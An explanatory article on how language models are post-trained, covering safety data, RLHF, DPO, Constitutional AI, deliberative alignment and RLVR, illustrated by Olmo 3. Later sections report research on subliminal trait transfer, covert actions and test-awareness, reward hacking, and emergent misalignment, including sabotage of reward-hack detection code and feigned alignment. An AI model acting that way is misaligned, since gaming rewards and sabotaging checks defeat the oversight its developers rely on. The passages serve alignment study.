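If every training example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, a model can achieve a low loss by refusing whenever the word appears, even when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers usually fix this by adding harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers. WildJailbreak, one of Ai2's sources, contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar.

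A small set of examples can also be enough to tune reasoning models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tuned several such models on 1,000 safety examples. Safety scores improved by about 40 per cent on average, and reasoning scores fell by about 1 per cent.

Ai2 used far more safety examples, about 86,000 for the larger Think model and 110,000 for Instruct. AMALIA's developers devoted about 0.7 per cent of their tuning tokens to safety. They took some of this data from an existing dataset, keeping only safe answers to prompts that a classifier had marked as unsafe or controversial.

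The number of examples does not determine the result. After instruction tuning, the larger Think model scored 64.8 on Ai2's safety tests and Instruct scored 92.1, although Instruct's own set had only about a quarter more safety examples. Instruct was also trained on the Think examples first. Even a score of 92.1 does not guarantee safety, and the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* warns that users can easily prompt such models to produce harmful content.

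The effect of safety examples on other abilities is also unclear. In Ai2's trials on OLMo 2, adding them lowered the non-reasoning model's average score from 29.0 to 27.0 and its coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. In the trial with reasoning traces, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9.

### Turning a normative framework into examples

People broadly agree that a model should not help with a poisoning, but they disagree about how it should answer questions on religion, politics or medical ethics. Whoever writes the example answers to these questions has to choose how the model should respond. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) made that choice explicit in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* by building a dataset around a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law.

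Seven specialists in three teams worked on it for about a year. They put questions to three models at a time and rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. If any answer was unacceptable, they kept the question and either wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or adapted an outside source. Under the framework, answers had to separate points of broad consensus from majority and minority opinions, and could leave a decision to the reader where Islamic tradition does.

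The result was 2,782 answers in Arabic and English. The researchers mixed them into a tuning set of nearly 3 million examples and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on it, then trained a baseline the same way without the new answers. The three team leaders compared the two models' responses to 150 new questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the model with the new answers in 51.3 per cent of judgements and the baseline in 14.4 per cent. The rest were ties or cases where both responses failed.

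The researchers also built pairs of better and worse answers for preference alignment. Adding these pairs gave no statistically significant improvement over the example answers alone. General test scores changed little, and the score on a test of Islamic knowledge went from 74.2 to 74.0. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a few thousand examples changed how the model handled moral questions without adding measurable knowledge.

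The comparison has weaknesses. The judges had helped to develop the framework, and they often disagreed about individual questions, with an agreement score of 0.142, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The preferred model also wrote an average of 340 words per answer, compared with 152 for the baseline, and longer answers tended to win. Sencar and colleagues note that the framework requires context and explanation, which make answers longer, but they cannot separate the benefit of this added content from a preference for length. They also caution that the data represents one expert framework, not the opinions of Muslims in general.

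### What a student takes from its teacher

When a developer tunes a model (often called the student) on examples written by another company's model (the teacher), the student also learns that company's choices about what to refuse, which views to present as neutral and which subjects to avoid.

Some traits that a student model picks up from its teacher's answers are easy to spot. For example, it may give the teacher's name as its own, because the answers mention the teacher's name and developer. Ai2 and AMALIA's developers both removed such text and added a few examples with correct information about their own models. Ai2 also filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, and responses in which at least 5 per cent of the characters were Chinese.

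Other behaviors are harder to trace. DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to the safety prompts for Olmo 3 Think, which scored 64.8 on the safety tests after tuning. A model of similar size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scored 63.6. The similar scores could mean that both models inherited R1's level of caution, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Filters of this kind screen for bias that appears in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. A student model tuned on those lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies made students more likely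 to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. If both models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The numbers contain no information about owls that another model could read, so a filter that examines their meaning would find nothing.

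On this evidence, Olmo 3 was at little risk of picking up hidden traits from its main teachers, since they came from other companies and had different base models. A company that uses one version of its own model to write training examples for the next is at greater risk. To guard against this, it would have to test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its answers, because inspecting the answers might not reveal them.

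## Learning from human preferences

Preference alignment trains a model on judgements of which of two answers is better, which instruction tuning leaves out. These comparisons are often easier to collect than example answers, since someone who could not write a good poem may still be able to pick the better of two. Even with plenty of examples, a model that imitates people will tend to repeat their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about the misconception, but it should not state it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

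Comparisons can also target a particular model's mistakes. Suppose the instruction-tuned model answers the ibuprofen question with an unqualified yes three times out of four. Training on more example answers would lower the probability of that response only indirectly, by raising the probability of others. Training on a comparison that marks it as the worse response can lower its probability directly.

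### How OpenAI collected its comparisons

In a 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT. Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on a test page, where OpenAI notified them that it could train on their data. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information.

The researchers chose their contractors partly by testing how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The contractors received training and written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, most of them sampled from the supervised model. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000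 to 1.2 million comparisons.

In the guidelines, OpenAI also had to decide which qualities mattered most. For the training data, it put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. When the contractors evaluated the finished models, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead.

Any two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably came from mistakes and some from real differences in taste. Raters can also share a bias, such as preferring answers that flatter them, and a high rate of agreement would not reveal it.

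### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison gives the order of two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

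The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either response. If A's score is higher by 1, the rater chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent of the time.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the instruction-tuned model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs one number for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. They then train it on the comparisons with this loss:

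loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to an answer that asks which tablets the person takes, and 0.2 to the unqualified yes. The predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first answer is then 73 per cent. If the rater does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers the yes, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, raising the score for the yes and lowering the other.

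Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, all of which may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

The formula also puts everyone's preferences on a single scale. If 27 per cent of raters choose the unqualified yes, the reward model learns to score the careful answer 1 point higher, whether those raters misread the question or wanted something different from the majority.

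OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy it scored had 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. To test how well such models generalise, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4 per cent of the time, and predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate.

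### Raising the reward without drifting

The next step is to train the policy, which starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, to produce responses with high scores. Training for the score alone would be risky, because the reward model has learned only from responses like those the instruction-tuned model writes, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. RLHF therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point:

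E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes to it, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of the log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), over the policy's own responses. The log-ratio is positive if a response has become more probable and negative if it has become less so, and the divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

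The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible answers: an unqualified yes, with a probability of 0.9 under the reference model and a reward of 0, and a careful answer, with a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the numerators are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 for the unqualified yes and 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for the careful answer. Dividing by their sum gives the careful answer a probability of 0.45. With β at 0.1, the careful answer's numerator is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and its probability rises to over 0.999.

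At the higher β, the policy stops at 0.45 because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward. A policy that always gave the careful answer would have a reward of 1, but its divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, would bring a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The reference model has an average reward of 0.10 and no penalty, so its total is 0.10. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.20, for a total of about 0.25.

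Because the formula multiplies the reference probability, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. But a language model assigns almost any text some tiny probability, so an extremely unusual response can dominate the policy if β is low enough and the reward model scores it highly enough.

### The PPO training loop

No one can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. OpenAI instead approached the optimum by trial and error, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO):

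1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. Another model, the value function, estimates the score that the policy can expect from each point in a response, and the program compares the actual result with this estimate.
4. Training makes tokens more probable if they led to a better result than expected, and less probable if they led to a worse one. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update.
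5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the loop repeats.

The process uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Rafailov and colleagues describe the process as complex and often unstable.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT using human preferences, and contractors preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This was strong evidence in 2022 that training on human judgements could make up for a large difference in size, at least on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made. GPT-3 did worse partly because of how the researchers prompted it. When its prompt included some worked examples, the largest InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85 to 71 per cent.

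In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in ordinary pretraining updates, and contractors liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without them.

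### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the reward model, the value function and the repeated sampling. They used the formula for the optimal policy in reverse, to calculate the rewards for which a given policy would be optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

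P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

This expression contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. The final step replaces π* with the policy in training and applies the same loss as for a reward model:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response))

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy replaces the reward model, because β times its log-ratio for a response serves as that response's reward.

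At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The predicted probability rises to σ(0.5), or 62 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.47.

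Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. In this example the weight is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weights, the model's output could degenerate.

DPO and RLHF in theory have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, but they can produce different models in practice. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas PPO keeps sampling and scoring new responses, so it can correct faults that appear during training if the reward model penalises them. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests, but their largest model had only 6 billion parameters.

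### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

DPO can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected responses while making both less probable. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one produce the same margin of 0.5, and the same loss of 0.47, as log-ratios of +2 and −3. But with the first pair, the preferred response is only 37 per cent as probable as it was under the reference model, even though the loss has fallen.

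This can happen because the same parameters determine the probabilities of both responses. A step that makes the rejected response less probable can also make a preferred response with similar wording less probable, and the loss still falls as long as the rejected one drops faster. Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, the lost probability goes to responses that no one compared, which may be better or worse than either of the pair.

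One remedy is to add the instruction-tuning loss for the preferred response to the DPO loss, so that training penalizes any fall in that response's probability. Developers can also keep the policy closer to the reference model with a higher β, smaller training steps or fewer pairs. If the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the responses in the pairs.

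However, a fall is not always a problem. If the preferred response is mediocre, a developer may want the model to produce something better.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, even when imitating the weak answer would make the model worse. The difference between the two answers, or delta, indicates the direction in which to improve. Ai2 used this idea when it chose the preference pairs for Olmo 3.

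They first tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Average number of sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Preferring 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
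| Preferring one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three sections to two turned nearly every word into a heading, which went far beyond anything in its training data. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can greatly exaggerate a difference between paired responses, even when the developer doesn't want it to.

The effect on general ability was smaller. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama to imitate the remaining preferred responses lowered its average test score from 63.9 to 56.1, while using DPO on the remaining pairs instead raised it slightly, to 64.5.

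Geng and colleagues then tried the method on a full post-training recipe. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, had learned from responses by models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which OpenAI's GPT-4o judged at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same instruction-tuned model but used no judge. They took every preferred response from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on average across 11 tests. As long as the preferred responses were not much worse than those of the model being trained, the size of the quality difference between preferred and rejected responses mattered most.

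### The preference stage of Olmo 3

For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 took the preferred responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. The lab filtered only the preferred responses, since errors in the rejected ones might provide a useful contrast. It trained the larger Think model on 200,000 of these pairs.

Ai2 chose this method partly because further imitation had stopped helping. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter Think model, another round of instruction tuning on Qwen3 32B responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which used the same responses as the preferred half of each pair, raised it to 72.9. This shows that the model learned something from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses that it did not learn from the preferred ones alone. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because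 the Qwen3 32B responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. But Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests, well above the model being trained, so the trial does not cleanly test learning from weak answers.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The first version of these pairs performed no better than the data from OLMo 2, apparently because nearly all the models writing the responses were good, so the responses in each pair differed too little. Ai2 then made sure that weak models contributed to every set of responses and always used the worst response as the rejected one. This raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4, compared with 51.9 before any preference training.

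Pairing a large model with a small one also introduces unintended differences. Large models write longer answers, so the student learns to be wordy as well as accurate. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ai2 kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on some mathematics tests, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred its shorter answers.

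Ai2 also divided each response's log-ratio in the loss by the response's length in tokens, so that long responses would not count for more. Because of this division, its β of 5 is not comparable with the 0.1 in the worked example. For a 500-token response, the total log-ratio is multiplied by 5/500, or 0.01.

The table gives the scores of the two 32-billion-parameter models before and after DPO. The Think scores come from the Allen Institute for AI's model card. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each chat answer with one from a baseline model.

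| Test | Think, before | Think, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

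DPO improved mathematics, code and chat in both models, with more room for improvement in Instruct, but it did not help them follow precise instructions. The technical report gives a smaller fall for Think on IFEval, from 83.7 to 82.3. Instruct also became slightly less safe on Ai2's tests. So Ai2 used preference training largely to improve ability, although developers introduced it mainly to make models match what people want. Most of Ai2's preference pairs reflect the relative strength of two models or the verdict of a third, not a human choice.

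Simplício and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method when they built AMALIA, the Portuguese model. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from their own instruction-tuned model, scored them with an existing reward model, and paired the best with the worst. This raised the average score but lowered scores in mathematics and instruction following. They suspect that the reward model favoured responses that did not strictly follow the request. For mathematics, they got better results by pairing responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, as Ai2 had.

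### Too much of a good score

More preference training can make a model worse. When Ai2 varied the number of preference pairs for Instruct, it found that beyond about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, scores for chat and logic puzzles stopped improving or fell, while scores on competition mathematics had not yet levelled off. Ai2 therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

Over-optimisation occurs when training a policy to score higher on an imperfect measure of quality makes its real quality decline. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a simulation because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated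 its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this model's choices between pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against each of these proxies.

As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

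- For reinforcement learning: d × (a − b log d)
- For best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score: d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, and would fall back to its starting value at a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

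Proxy and gold scores differ partly because a response can get a high proxy score either by being good or by being overrated by the reward model. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of each extra point of proxy score reflects better quality. Such errors would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that there must be another cause as well, such as the policy producing unusual responses for which the proxy no longer tracks quality.

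Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as ending training early, and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A developer therefore needs to know how far a reward model can be trusted before the policy goes too far. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this limit to the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

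√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. If K is too small, the policy leaves some of the available improvement unused, and if it is too large, the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Their remedy is to let K grow in proportion to log M. A hundred times as much data, from 10,000 comparisons to a million, would then justify a budget only 1.5 times as large and increase the gain by about 22 per cent.

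Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The formula doesn't give the exact budget for a new model, so a developer would still need trial runs. A simulated judge is also more consistent than a group of people. They also mention other remedies, including combining several reward models and adjusting their scores pessimistically.

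Ai2 removed the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage that follows DPO, and Ettinger and colleagues report that this did not lead to over-optimisation. A program can check the answers to most of the prompts at that stage, so their rewards do not depend on a model's prediction of what people prefer.

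## Training on written rules, AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and developers need new comparisons whenever they change the guidelines. People also struggle to judge some answers, such as long proofs or large programs. Developers therefore now combine human judgements with feedback from language models that judge answers against written rules and programs that check whether answers are correct. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, all the rewards come from programs and an AI judge.

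### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

They started with a model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, which would comply with many harmful requests. The supervised stage used this model to produce better answers:

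1. The model answered a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The researchers' software picked a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its own answer in that light.
3. The model rewrote the answer. It went through steps 2 and 3 four times for each prompt, with a new random principle each time.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

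"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used about 183,000 harmful prompts, three-quarters of them written by a language model. The model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but its first rewrite still removed most of the harm. Large models did about as well when asked to rewrite the answer without criticising it first.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model used a randomly chosen principle to pick the better one. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the label, so a choice with a probability of 80 per cent had less influence than one with a probability of 100 per cent. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and then used reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

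They also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it chose. This pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the trained model's responses became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better. This may be because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99 per cent pushes the scores of two answers 4.6 points apart, while a label of 60 per cent pushes them only 0.4 points apart. With the limit, the policy therefore gains much less reward by exaggerating whatever the judge favours.

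Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. It almost never evaded a question, and usually explained its objections. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The human labels came from an earlier project whose workers had often rewarded evasive answers, whereas the workers who judged the finished models were told to prefer an explanation. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

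Human judgement still entered through the principles, the helpfulness comparisons and a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues chose the principles ad hoc and thought that a wider group should redevelop them. They argued that every developer must choose principles, even if it never writes them down. The 16 written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect no one can summarise.

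### Published rules as training material

The rules have since grown from a short list into long public documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for its rules. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations, produce answers that fit it and rank possible answers. Claude can therefore use the same text to produce both example answers for instruction tuning and judgements for preference alignment.

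OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. It ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. OpenAI initially intended it as a guide for the people who write and judge training answers, and said it was also exploring whether models could learn from the text directly.

These documents let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended. They don't show how closely the model follows them, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't fully reflect the Model Spec. General rules are also open to interpretation. A rule to be helpful but careful about medicines could justify either a short answer to the ibuprofen question or a long list of warnings, and the AI judge's interpretation determines which one training makes more likely.

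### Reasoning over the rules

In Constitutional AI, the judge is given the principles, but the trained model learns only from the results. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI developed for its reasoning models, in which the model learns the rules themselves and reasons about them before answering.

The researchers put the relevant part of a safety policy in the prompt and had a model write out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, which could also see the policy, selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the selected examples. Because the reasoning still refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model can predict it well only by learning the rules. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that could see the policy and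 the answer but not the reasoning.

Guan and colleagues report that the method made models better at resisting attempts to get around their safety training and less likely to refuse harmless requests. A model that recalls the rule can work out whether it applies to a request that only looks dangerous.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a different problem. They trained two OpenAI models on principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

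These figures may overstate the benefit in ordinary use. After training, the models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common.

### Rewards from automatic checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and sets the reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 if the answer's result matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

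Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Instead of using a value function as PPO does, GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

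If the policy writes eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes every token in the two correct answers more probable and every token in the six wrong ones less probable. Because the program checks only the result, training also reinforces any faulty steps in a correct answer.

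Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 made several changes to this method for Olmo 3. They left out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. The division doubles the advantages when half the answers are correct but triples them when only one in eight is, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. The original method also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 gets. Ai2 averaged over the tokens of all the answers together, so long wrong answers no longer get a smaller penalty per token.

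If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Ai2 discarded such groups and drew new prompts until each batch was full. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it also removed in advance any prompt that the model answered correctly more than five times out of eight.

The policy can therefore learn only from problems it sometimes solves. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that, under certain conditions, RLVR mainly teaches a model to give answers on the first attempt that it could already find in several attempts. This would still be useful to someone who asks a question only once.

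### What Olmo 3 gained

Ai2's reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think covers four areas.

| Area | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | A program compares the result with a known answer |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | A program checks up to five requirements, and all must be met |
| Code | 23,110 | A program runs the code against tests |
| General chat | 21,387 | Alibaba's Qwen3 32B gives a score from 0 to 1, in some cases by comparison with a reference answer |

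Most of the computation went into generating the answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. The larger model's run used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to update the parameters, and those 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting.

The next table compares the 32-billion-parameter Think model after DPO with two later versions. Olmo 3 had 750 steps of reinforcement learning and Olmo 3.1 had 2,300.

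| Test | After DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar checkable instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

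The largest gains were in following precise instructions, which DPO had not improved. Some of the IFEval gain probably comes from practice, because Ai2 took some of the training requirements from that test. But the score also nearly doubled on IFBench, which was new to the model. The longer run reversed DPO's entire gain in the chat score. The safety score rose by 18 points even though the training prompts had no separate safety category, so the cause is unclear.

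Olmo 3.1 Instruct improved even more in mathematics. Its AIME score rose from 23.3 to 57.9, but its chat score fell from 69.7 to 59.8.

### Reward hacking

Even an automatic check can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a prompt asks about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets and requires an answer of under 50 words that includes the word "pharmacist". A program that checks only those two requirements would give full marks to the single word "Pharmacist". Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. In programming tasks, a model might make the tests pass without solving the problem.

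Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing several kinds of task in the training data may prevent some reward hacking. When Ai2 trained a model only on precise instructions, its IFEval score rose but its chat score fell. A model trained on the full mix had a similar IFEval score and kept a high chat score, because the AI judge continued to reward well-written replies. Models trained on one area also earned higher rewards in that area during training than the mixed model did, but did no better on the final tests.

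Reward hacking can also affect behaviour far from the original task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were open to cheating.

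The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that no one had trained it to, including cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it used software tools.

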